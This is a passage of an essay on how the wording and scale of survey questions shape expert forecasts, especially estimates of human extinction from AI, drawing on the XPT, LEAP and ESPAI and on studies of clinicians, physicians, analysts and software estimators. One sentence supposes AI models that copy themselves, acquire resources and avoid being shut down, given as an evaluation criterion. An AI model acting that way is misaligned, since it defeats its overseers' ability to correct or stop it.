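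The better measure depends on the purpose. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forecasts and how to combine them, gives the example of a hurricane. A 0.1% chance of a major one may not justify any preparation, a 1% chance could justify a lot, and a 10% chance could mean ordering people to leave. Someone choosing between these responses needs to know which power of ten is correct, so log-odds are the better measure. Percentage points are better for a government calculating the expected deaths from a disaster, since moving from 1% to 10% adds a hundred times as many expected deaths as moving from 0.01% to 0.1%.

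### How far apart AI experts are

The XPT asked about human extinction from AI by three dates. The specialists and the superforecasters moved closer together or further apart over time, depending on the measure:

| Extinction from AI by | AI specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 200 | 5.3 |
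| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.07 | about 37 | 3.6 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | about 8 | 2.1 |

In points, the groups disagree most about 2100. In log-odds, they disagree most about 2030, when both thought the risk was tiny.

Individual answers were much further apart than the medians. Among specialists and superforecasters together, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, which is nearly 400,000 times higher. These figures leave out seven people who answered exactly zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Replacing each zero with a tiny number would make the measured spread depend on the number chosen. Log-odds are generally a weak measure of differences between tiny probabilities. On that scale, one in a million is as far from one in a billion as 0.1% is from 50%, but probably few people can tell the first two apart.

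Looking only at the middle half of the answers avoids most of this trouble. For the XPT's AI specialists, the middle half of the answers about extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, a gap of about 12 points or 4.0 in log-odds. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 81%, a gap of 51 points or 2.3 in log-odds. The gap for mathematics was therefore about four times the gap for extinction in percentage points, but only a little over half of it in log-odds.

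The measure also affects whether people seem to have changed their minds. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics, and called this both a 250-fold difference and a gap of about 25 points. The sceptics said they would move from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That shift would close less than 4% of the gap in percentage points but 40% in log-odds. The concerned group would also become more worried, so the real gap would close by less.

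Ratios suit these forecasts for another reason, which is that people often reach them by multiplying. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls how Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015. Silver listed the stages that Trump still had to survive and gave each a 50% chance, and six halves multiplied together make 1.6%. Someone who gave each stage 70% would have said 12%. A modest disagreement about each step thus becomes a sevenfold disagreement about the result. (Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was too low. One likely reason is that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.)

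Asking experts to count nested groups of worlds helps them to be coherent, but each step gives them another chance to differ, so their final figures could be further apart than if they had written down a single number. The differences could still be useful, since the researcher would learn which step the experts disagree about.

### Unsure, or in disagreement?

A wide range of forecasts can mean that each expert is unsure, or that experts are confident of different things. For some LEAP questions, researchers can separate these, because panelists give a range as well as a best guess. For example, they forecast the share of US work hours that people will do with the help of generative AI in 2030. Each expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure with a 25% chance that the truth is below it, and a high figure with a 25% chance that the truth is above it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025),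 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, fit a probability distribution to each expert's three numbers and then mix all the distributions into one. The variance of the mixture, meaning the average squared distance from its mean, is the sum of two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *i*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *i*])

Here *Y* is the quantity, *i* is an expert picked at random, E is an average, and "| *i*" means "according to expert *i*". The first term is the average of the experts' own variances and measures how unsure they are. The second is the variance of their expected values and measures how much they disagree.

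Suppose one expert expects 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 10. Their variances average (25 + 100) / 2 = 62.5. Their expected values each lie 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 162.5, and disagreement makes up 62% of it.

A related survey asked economists and AI specialists about the economy between October 2025 and February 2026, and split the variance in a similar way:

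| Survey and quantity | Uncertainty within experts | Disagreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, all questions that asked for a range | 49% | 51% |
| LEAP, work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| LEAP, AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales, 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| Economists' survey, US economic growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| Economists' survey, US economic growth, 2050 | 73% | 27% |
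| Economists' survey, share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 48% | 52% |

Experts agree more about economic growth in 2030 than about most things, presumably because growth has a long record that they all know. The economists' survey also split the variance in growth forecasts for 2030 by whether AI progress turns out to be rapid. Differences between the rapid scenario and the others accounted for only about 5% of that variance, so learning which scenario had come true would reduce it very little.

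The format may have influenced these shares. The economists' survey asked for 10th and 90th percentiles, while LEAP asked for 25th and 75th percentiles. Both analyses also have to assume a shape for each expert's distribution, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the result depends on this assumption, especially in the tails.

The part labelled disagreement also includes noise, such as differences between one expert's answers on different days. A better format could remove this noise, but the gain might be small. If a fifth of the disagreement in LEAP is noise, removing all the noise would cut the total variance by about 10% and the standard deviation by about 5%. Researchers would have to ask the same experts the same question twice to measure the noise.

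The split is also nearly useless for the probability of a single rare event. If an expert gives an event a probability of *p*, the variance of the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't) is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose half of a panel says 1% and the other half says 10%. The average is 5.5%, so the total variance is 0.055 × 0.945, or about 0.052. The variance between experts is 0.045², or about 0.002. Disagreement makes up only about 4% of the total, even though half of the panel thinks the event is ten times as likely as the other half does. The roughly even split in LEAP can't be carried over to forecasts of extinction.

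### How a scale moves answers

When people turn a vague belief into a number, the scale influences their answer, and different scales push it in different directions. For example, when people can write any percentage they like, suspiciously many write 50. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined this in a 1999 paper, *Fifty-fifty = 50%?*, and concluded that many of these people mean "fifty-fifty" in the loose sense of "who knows?" Showing people an explicit scale from 0 to 100 reduced the number of 50s.

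A few such answers can create a large spread. If 90 of 100 experts give an event a 1% chance and the other ten write 50% to mean that they have no idea, the median is still 1%, but those ten answers raise the mean from 1% to 5.9% and the standard deviation from 0 to nearly 15 points. People who mean "no idea" may be less inclined to write "500 out of 1,000 worlds", which would be an advantage of the hypothetical-world question, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI experts.

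At the bottom of the scale, the smallest answer that the form allows can hide disagreement. Take five experts whose beliefs differ by a factor of ten each time:

| Belief | Count out of 100, if 0 seems too strong | Count out of 100, rounded | Count out of 1,000, rounded | Count out of 100,000 | 1 in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
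| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| **Median** | **1%** | **0%** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |

If the question asks about 100 worlds and the experts refuse to write 0, four of the five answer 1 and appear to agree on 1%. The scale produces this agreement, and the median is ten times too high. If they round down to 0 instead, the median is zero.

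Many people also round their answers when the scale would let them be exact, and this loses information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) reports how much accuracy fell when forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament were rounded more and more coarsely. An early version of the study used 764,448 forecasts. Skilled and experienced forecasters lost the most accuracy. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the study's co-authors, writes on the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's website that precision helped most for very small probabilities, where the difference between 5% and 2%, for example, can matter for policy. So a count out of a hundred worlds is probably too coarse for good forecasters. But the tournament had few questions about very rare events, so the study does not show that anybody can distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million.

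The size of the denominator may matter even when rounding doesn't. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a review by Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), reports that people generally find "1 in 20 people" riskier than "5%", and "10 in 200" riskier than "1 in 20", although all three are equal. These findings are about reading numbers, whereas experts in a survey have to write them. But if experts choose a number to match their feeling about how big the risk is, a format that makes numbers feel bigger will lead them to give lower probabilities. Someone who would write 5% may feel that 50 dead worlds out of 1,000 is too many. Something similar could explain why forensic clinicians gave lower probabilities of violence on a scale with more room for small probabilities.

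The 1-in-X format allows answers of any size, but a larger X means a smaller risk. Schneider and colleagues note that readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 sometimes think the second is likelier because 700 is more than 500. Some people who fill in X presumably make the same mistake. Averaging the X values can also mislead. If one expert writes 1 in 10 and another writes 1 in 1,000, the average X is 505, which gives a probability of about 0.2%, but the average of the two probabilities is about 5%. The median avoids this problem when there is a single middle answer, because converting every X to a probability only reverses the order of the answers.

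In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts marked several probabilities on the same line, which showed only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with so little guidance and seemed to space their marks to look attractive. If so, the distance between two probabilities depended partly on how many other marks were on the line.

Irrelevant numbers can also pull answers towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that titotal cites, people watched a wheel of fortune before estimating how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, and those who saw a high number gave higher estimates. Anchoring can reduce the spread among people who see the same number and increase it among people who see different ones. titotal thinks it also happens among experts on existential risk. If a prominent thinker guesses 5% in a report, readers adopt something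 close to 5%, and it soon looks like the moderate view. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the norm.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The most dramatic case is the public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. Its 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams's account of the tournament. They first gave percentages. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of risks and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

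| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters, percentages | Specialists, percentages | Public, percentages | Public, 1 in X with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The last row gives the 600,000-fold drop that Karger described. The median for extinction from any cause fell further, by a factor of 750,000. Neither survey asked respondents to picture other worlds or chose them for their knowledge of AI, so the result is evidence about how the general public answers on a response scale with examples beside it.

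Respondents in each survey sensibly rated extinction from AI as less probable than extinction from any cause. AI accounted for 40% of the total risk when they answered in percentages and half when they answered in the form "1 in X". They seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the two risks compare, but not of how large either one is.

The public's answers were badly inconsistent across the surveys. With percentages, their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. In the follow-up, their estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 1 in 30 million, which is 300 times lower even though the longer period includes the shorter one. The 0.001% answer for 2030 also rules out the simplest explanation of the drop, that people don't know how to write a tiny percentage.

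Because the scale and the examples changed together, only two of the four possible combinations have figures:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentages** | 5% | Not tested |
| **1 in X** | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change had lowered the answers. One suspected the examples, since a list full of very rare events should pull answers down. Another, who had first raised the issue, expected the drop to persist with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds used for things like lotteries and percentages for things like elections. This reader suggested that some people just want to report that extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely. They would write something like 0.1% on a percentage scale, but 1 in 1,000 sounds like a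 high risk, so they would write 1 in a million on an odds scale.

To separate the explanations, the first reader proposed showing one group the lightning and presidential examples as percentages, and another group only everyday odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on 5 and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The group shown rare events should give lower figures if the examples matter most, while the group shown everyday odds should give lower figures if the scale matters most.

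The medians suggest that the examples had at least some effect on the answers. Both 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are just below the 1 in 10 million chance of a newborn becoming president, where someone might put an event they consider even less likely.

titotal argues that anchoring may have worked in both directions, since percentages in daily life nearly always lie between 1 and 100 and so may have pulled the first answers up. People may also think it modest to avoid very low numbers. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Someone who gives 5% for every unfamiliar danger will overestimate nearly all of them. But this is no reason to treat the public's lower figure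 for human extinction, 1 in 15 million, as accurate. At least one of the public's two answers must be wrong by several powers of ten, and both could be.

### Would experts move as far?

This matters for AI forecasts because both the XPT and ESPAI asked experts for percentages, and ESPAI's median answer of 5% has become one of the most quoted numbers about AI risk. The reader who first raised the issue asked whether, if the survey had asked for odds, people would now be quoting the median AI expert as saying 1 in 50,000.

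A member of the institute's staff replied, in a personal capacity, that the result had surprised the team, but that the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public. Most of the experts already had opinions about the risks, so the question had less influence on their answers. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and should notice that 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same.

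The critic agreed but pointed out that this doesn't show how much less the two groups would move than the public. An effect of six powers of ten can shrink a great deal and still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three powers of ten and the experts' by four, the staff member would be right that both groups moved less than the public. But the experts' median for extinction from AI would then be about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' about 1 in 260,000. The change of scale would have nearly closed the eightfold gap between the two groups, which the XPT's months of argument barely reduced.

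That is hypothetical, and I doubt experts would move so far. Someone who has told colleagues for years that the risk is 5% will convert it to 1 in 20 without much thought. An expert's resistance to the format could come from careful reasoning about AI or from remembering a number, so it is not evidence of accuracy. The XPT's participants received background material that included earlier expert estimates where these existed, so even those without a settled view had seen some percentages before they gave their own.

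The format is most likely to change the answers of experts who have never put a number on the risk, and a survey of thousands of AI researchers will include many of them. Their answers could fall by several powers of ten, while those of experts who already have a figure in mind would stay the same. The spread in log-odds could therefore grow even if the median hardly changed.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the institute, describes its plan to test whether top forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. The institute was also testing new ways of asking, including having people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of giving a number.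 A reader suggested having people first choose a tenfold range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

Morris says this matters for policy because, if forecasters can't tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would have governments treat every forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. The reader replied that people rarely think about one-in-100-million events, so they will often write 0.001% when they should write something much lower, and seldom the reverse. Since the XPT reported medians, a few people writing far too low a number would not have mattered.

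The median protects against a few careless answers but not against a format that shifts most people's answers, and in the public survey the median fell by nearly six powers of ten. The institute does not appear to have published the results of its tests, or to have asked the 1-in-X question of the specialists and superforecasters whose percentages people still quote.

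## Do professionals respond to frequency questions as students do?

Nobody knows how much the XPT specialists' answers would have changed on another scale, but researchers have varied the question format with other professionals, including forensic psychiatrists, physicians, intelligence analysts and software developers. These professionals' answers shifted with the format much as students' answers do. Whether the change helped them depended mostly on what they had to count.

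### A hundred patients nobody had seen

Two cancer specialists in Amsterdam had trouble with the frequency question itself. They were helping computer scientists and psychologists build a model for choosing treatments for oesophageal cancer. The model needed almost 3,000 probabilities, such as the chance that a tumour of a certain shape and length had grown to a certain depth. The hospital's records were too sparse and published studies contained hardly anything usable, so the specialists had to provide the numbers.

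*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* reports that the team began with three standard methods. One was the bare line that the specialists disliked. Another was to ask them to picture 100 patients with certain features and say how many would have another feature, which they found "demanding, if not impossible". The cancer is rare in the Netherlands, and the whole hospital treated only about a hundred people with it each year, so the specialists would have had to invent most of the 100 patients with one particular kind of tumour.

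The third method used lotteries. In the usual version, the expert chooses between a bet on the event and a bet with known odds, and the interviewer adjusts the odds until the two seem equally attractive. The specialists found many of the bets hard to conceive, because they involved rare or unethical situations, and the method was too slow for thousands of probabilities. (A bet on human extinction would have the further defect that nobody could collect the winnings.)

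After more than a year of this, the team returned to asking about likelihood. Each question described one patient, for example someone with a tumour of a given shape and less than 5 cm long, and asked how likely it was that the tumour had reached a given layer of the oesophageal wall and gone no further. A scale marked with numbers and words appeared next to the question. The team chose this wording over frequencies because many of the patient types were rare. The specialists now gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour and finished the first part of the model, about a thousand numbers, in two months.

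When the team tried that part on 155 real patients, the cancer stage it gave the highest probability matched the recorded stage for 94 of them (61%). But the team never built a model from frequency answers, so we don't know whether one would have done worse. The specialists had also become more used to expressing their experience in numbers by then.

The single-patient questions seem to have worked because they reminded the specialists of people they had treated. When the specialists couldn't recall similar patients, they relied on what they knew about how tumours grow. They could also reason about groups once they had a starting point. After judging tumours of one shape, they said that patients with another shape were "10% worse off". The team took this to mean that, at each depth but the last, one patient in ten would have had a tumour one level deeper if the tumour had been the second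 shape.

An AI expert who has to picture 1,000 worlds is worse off than the specialists, who could have made up patients by varying ones they remembered. No expert remembers a world that AI destroyed. The lack of such memories doesn't much favour the single-case question either, because remembering individual patients was part of what helped the specialists. On extinction, both questions leave the expert with general theory and no comparable cases to check it against.

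### Numbers that follow the scale

Forensic clinicians assess whether psychiatric patients are likely to become violent, so they have many cases to remember. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave 137 of them descriptions of eight invented patients. Most were psychologists, and they had practised for 12 years on average. They estimated the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years, then said whether the patient was dangerous and whether they would force treatment if the patient refused it.

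Half the clinicians marked the probability on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The others had a scale with more room at the bottom. It started at "less than 1 chance in 1,000", went up through 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and ended at "greater than 40%". The same patients looked about half as likely to be violent on the second scale:

| | Scale in steps of 10% | Scale with more small probabilities |
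|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: average probability of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Clinicians: patients called dangerous | 33% | 33% |
| Clinicians: patients they would force into treatment | 35% | 35% |
| Students and others: average probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Students and others: patients called dangerous | 37% | 31% |

The last two rows come from an earlier experiment in which 191 people, most of them students, judged 32 such patients. Experience made the estimates only somewhat steadier, but it did make the decisions steadier. The clinicians called the same share of patients dangerous on either scale, while the share that students called dangerous fell from one scale to the other.

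The order of the eight patients also held across the two scales, and their average probabilities on the two had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. One patient ranked third or fourth most likely to be violent on both scales but averaged 52% on one and 27% on the other. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the probabilities as a row of boxes from low to high. The students' answers fit this well, since they typically began to call a patient dangerous at 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second, both about 60% of the way along the row.

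If AI experts do the same, their ranking of risks is more trustworthy than their numbers. The ranking would be enough to decide which danger to study first, but not whether the risk from AI justifies a costly restriction. The clinicians' steady decisions are not evidence that AI experts would decide as steadily, because the clinicians made such decisions for a living and AI experts have no comparable practice in acting on a probability of extinction.

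Slovic and Monahan thought the numbers might have more meaning if the question asked for a frequency, such as how many of 100 patients with given characteristics would be violent. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, tested this on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, using summaries of real cases and asking about harm within six months of leaving hospital. They sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians still gave lower estimates on the scale with more small probabilities, even when they were asked for frequencies or taught how to make such judgments.

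Clinicians gave lower figures on average when they answered in frequencies than in probabilities, but they judged a patient to be more dangerous when the same figure was given as a frequency ("10 out of 100") than as a probability ("10%"). Slovic and colleagues attribute the greater perceived danger to the more frightening images that frequencies call up, since "2 out of 10" makes people think of two actual attackers. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues report in *Communicating violence risk* that clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely".

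Both effects would occur if clinicians choose a number to match their feeling about the patient. Similarly, an AI expert might give a probability of 5% or a frequency of 30 worlds out of 1,000 while feeling equally worried. A minister may also be as worried by the second figure as by the first, but an economist who multiplies it by the number of lives at stake will get a result 40% lower. The results don't show which of the clinicians' figures was closer to the truth.

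### When the numbers are already on the page

Among professionals, the best result for frequencies came from physicians. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, describe an experiment they also reported in 1998. An interviewer visited 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, who had practised for 14 years on average, and gave each four problems about what a positive test means. Two used probabilities and two used natural frequencies, which are counts from following one group of people through the test.

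In the bowel cancer problem, for instance, 0.3% of people have the disease, the test detects half of these cases, and 3% of healthy people also test positive. In natural frequencies, 30 of every 10,000 people have the disease and 15 of them test positive, as do 300 of the healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive test has the disease is therefore 15 out of 315, or just under 5%. The physicians reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies.

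One of them, a 59-year-old clinic director, calculated the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram by adding the test's detection rate to its false-alarm rate, which gave 90%. When he reached the bowel cancer problem, which was stated in natural frequencies, he said "But that's so easy" and solved it.

Medical students did the same problems, so the two groups can be compared directly:

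| Share of correct reasoning | Probabilities | Natural frequencies | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 medical students and first-year interns | 18% | 57% | 39 |
| 48 physicians | 10% | 46% | 36 |

The physicians did slightly worse than the students in both forms but gained about as much from frequencies. Physicians over 40 answered 21% of questions correctly across both forms, compared with 35% for those aged 40 and under.

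The students also saw a version that gave only the probability that a person both has the disease and tests positive, and the probability that a person tests positive. They reasoned correctly 50% of the time on this version, compared with 57% when given the full natural frequencies. Most of the improvement was therefore available from probabilities alone, as long as the first multiplication was already done. The nested-sets explanation of the student experiments predicts roughly this.

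A researcher on a related project visited 20 German public health centres as a client, took an HIV test at each, and asked the counsellor what a positive result would mean for a man in no known risk group. Fifteen of the 20 said it was 99.9% or 100% certain that he would have the virus. By Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's figures, about one such man in 10,000 is infected and tests positive, and about one uninfected man in 10,000 also tests positive, so a man who tested positive would have about a 50% chance of being infected.

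Intelligence analysts made similar mistakes before a short lesson. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. The problems concerned strangers who were equally likely to belong to Group A or Group B. In one, 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B had some attribute, and the stranger had it too. Of 100 people from each group, 44 would have the attribute and 42 of those would be from Group A, so the stranger has a 95% chance of being from Group A and a 5% chance of being from Group B. Someone who confuses these chances with the share of each group that has the attribute will answer 42% and 2%, which add up to 44% instead of 100%.

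The trainees' two answers should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 91%. Mandel then showed the trainees how to draw the problem as a tree of counts and read the answer off it. Afterwards the average sum was 99%, and the share of trainees whose answers always added up to 100% rose from 54% to 83% (leaving out three who had mostly answered fifty-fifty before the lesson). Accuracy did not differ significantly between trainees on the junior and senior courses.

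Mandel had no comparison group, and the trainees may have improved partly through practice. The lesson also told them that the two answers must add up to 100%, which would help anyone on a test of whether they do. Still, the trainees answered in percentages both times, so if the tree helped them, it did so as a way of thinking on paper, and the question didn't need to change.

Both experiments, like the medical problems given to students, gave people the facts and tested only whether they could combine them. AI experts have to estimate figures such as the 0.3% themselves.

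### Estimators who could remember the last project

Software developers come closer to real forecasting, because they predict how long their own work will take and later find out. Managers commonly ask them for a minimum and a maximum number of hours that they are 90% sure the actual number will fall between. According to Jørgensen's *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, such ranges typically contain the actual number only about 60% of the time.

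In Jørgensen's alternative, someone other than the estimator sets the limits of the range, and the estimator gives the probability that the project will stay within them. In an experiment, 29 developers and project managers at a Norwegian company estimated 10 past projects as training and then 30 past maintenance tasks. After each one, they learned how many hours it had actually taken. Half answered the usual question, and the other half gave the probability that the actual hours would be between 50% and 200% of their best guess.

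| | Usual question: stated confidence | Usual question: ranges that held the truth | Fixed range: stated confidence | Fixed range: ranges that held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training projects | 90% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| Tasks 1–10 | 90% | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| Tasks 11–20 | 90% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| Tasks 21–30 | 90% | 81% | 71% | 73% |

People given the fixed range were well calibrated almost from the start, while those asked the usual question needed about 40 rounds of feedback to get within 9 points.

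Jørgensen then repeated the comparison on 70 real projects at two companies, with a manager choosing at random which question each project got. On the 47 projects with the usual question, estimators gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of, and the true value fell inside 74% of the time. On the 23 projects with fixed limits, estimators were 88% confident on average and right 87% of the time. This result makes the fixed-limits method look a little better than it is, because estimators answered two questions per project, and one was whether the project would take more than half the expected time, which is usually easy to get right. The laboratory experiment avoided this problem by asking about both limits at once.

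Neither question mentions frequencies, but Jørgensen explains the difference in terms of them. A manager judging how likely a project is to overrun by more than 50% can recall that about one past project in ten did so, and that count answers the question directly. To give a 90% maximum, the manager has to find the past project whose overrun only a tenth of the others exceeded, work out that overrun as a percentage, and apply it to the new estimate. Jørgensen does not know whether estimators go through either process. Another of his papers, *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, suggests that many don't go through the second, because software professionals tend to ignore the confidence level when they choose a range.

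Slides from Simula, the Norwegian research laboratory where Jørgensen did this work, describe a more direct test of counting. Nineteen teams at one company estimated a project that had just started. Some gave their 90% range as usual, while others first laid out how far the estimates for similar past projects had missed. If a team expects 1,000 hours, for example, and nine in ten similar projects overran by 60% or less, its maximum should be 1,600 hours. The teams that started from past errors were much more realistic about the uncertainty, and two further trials on real work had the same result.

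Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, rescored the experiment for 28 of the professionals and found that the fixed-range group's better calibration came with ranges about a quarter wider, relative to their midpoints. Neither group could tell which tasks were uncertain. So people given the fixed range learned how often they were wrong in general, much as the Konstanz students knew their usual quiz scores without knowing which answers to doubt. The fixed-range group still did about 8% better on a score that rewards both good calibration and narrow ranges.

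This matters for LEAP because its panelists also choose a range to match a fixed level of confidence. If they behave like the software professionals, their ranges are too narrow, and some of the apparent disagreement between experts is uncertainty that each of them left out.

### What the advice rests on

Formal protocols for expert elicitation mostly deal with quantities. In 2014 the European Food Safety Authority published guidance based on three of them. In one, named after the statistician Roger Cooke, experts give fixed percentiles, such as the value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. Experts who do well on questions with known answers then get more weight. In another, the Sheffield method developed by Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues, experts can either give the values that divide their belief into equal parts or place a stock of chips in bins that cover fixed ranges. Placing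 chips resembles answering a frequency question, but the chips stand for shares of one person's belief and not for cases, so the task is closer to Jørgensen's fixed range.

Protocols for eliciting quantities from experts often involve a frequency, such as the share of a country's herds that carry a disease. Those herds are real and inspectors could test them, so advice that works for such questions doesn't necessarily apply to questions about 1,000 imagined worlds.

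Recommendations to use frequency wording for single cases have often relied on evidence from other people or other tasks. Slovic and Monahan based their suggestion about 100 patients on the work of Gigerenzer and of Cosmides and Tooby, who had mostly tested students and laypeople on quizzes and textbook problems. When the suggestion was tested six years later, the clinicians' judgments still depended on the scale they were given. Slovic and Monahan also suggested placing each patient on a scale next to events with well-known probabilities, much as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it showed the public the odds of death by lightning.

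Advice about *presenting* risks is no more settled. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) tries to reconcile two publications from that year. A review found that health professionals and consumers understand natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that natural frequencies are not the best format for explaining the benefits and harms of a treatment. Gigerenzer thinks the two publications use the term in different senses. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, reports an experiment in which people understood weather forecasts better as "10% chance" than as "1 time in 10". All of this research is about how people understand risks and forecasts they are given, so a survey designer who cites it in support of a question for AI experts is applying it to a different task.

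### Where AI experts fall

The professionals differed most in what they could remember or look up, and questions about AI differ in the same way:

| What the experts had to go on | Who | What the change of wording did | A similar question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases whose outcomes they knew | Software estimators | Reduced overconfidence when the question suited their memories | Will a model reach a given score on a given test by next June? |
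| Many past cases, probably with patchy knowledge of outcomes | Forensic clinicians | Lowered the numbers, which still followed the scale | How many companies will AI agents break into, if most keep it quiet? |
| A few remembered cases | Cancer specialists | Made the question nearly impossible to answer | Will hackers using AI black out a large city? |
| Figures supplied by the researcher | Physicians, intelligence analysts | Improved the arithmetic | What do an expert's own estimates for each step imply together? |
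| No cases at all | Nobody in these studies | Unknown | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? |

Most capability questions belong in the first row. Developers publish test scores and release dates, so an expert can count how often models have reached a target within a year. It may be better to count the errors in old forecasts, which are also known. Past rates of progress mislead if progress speeds up, but an expert who finds that most milestones in the last 20 forecasts came early also learns something about the speedup. The software teams did the equivalent when they tabulated past overruns before setting a maximum.

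The developers in Jørgensen's experiment learned the true answer after every task, and even the group given the worse question improved steadily. Few AI experts ever see their forecasts scored, so they would lack this advantage.

None of the professionals had to answer anything like the catastrophe questions in the last row. The cancer specialists came closest, but they could not picture a hundred patients of a particular kind even though they had treated people with the disease. They noticed that they were inventing patients because they knew what real ones looked like. An expert on AI risk can write down a number of worlds, such as "50", but has no real ones to compare them with.

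## What do the wording experiments in AI expert surveys show?

No published survey appears to have asked AI experts in how many imagined worlds an event would happen. ESPAI, the XPT and LEAP mostly ask for the probability of a single event or the year by which it will have happened. But ESPAI has randomly varied other parts of its wording since 2016. These experiments show how far AI experts' answers move when the wording changes and what sort of mistakes the experts make, though they don't test frequency questions.

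Newer experiments may exist. In November 2025, one of LEAP's authors replied to a critical post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that the panel's surveys would include "tests on framing and the elicitation environment". The institute does not seem to have published the results. AI Impacts also ran ESPAI in 2024, and its *FAQ* on the survey's methods described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but they don't seem to be out either. The latest published answers are therefore from October 2023, although Grace and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in 2025. The forecasts are now old, but the comparisons between randomly assigned groups are less dated because both groups answered in the same month.

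### Giving a year or giving a probability

An expert with a settled view about when AI will be able to do every human task has, in effect, a curve showing the probability that this will have happened by each future year. To find points on the curve, researchers can name a year and ask for a probability (the fixed-years framing), or name a probability and ask for a year (the fixed-probabilities framing). ESPAI assigned each respondent to one framing at random, so both halves should have produced the same curve, apart from chance.

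They did not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers before any processing:

| | AI can do every task | AI can do every occupation |
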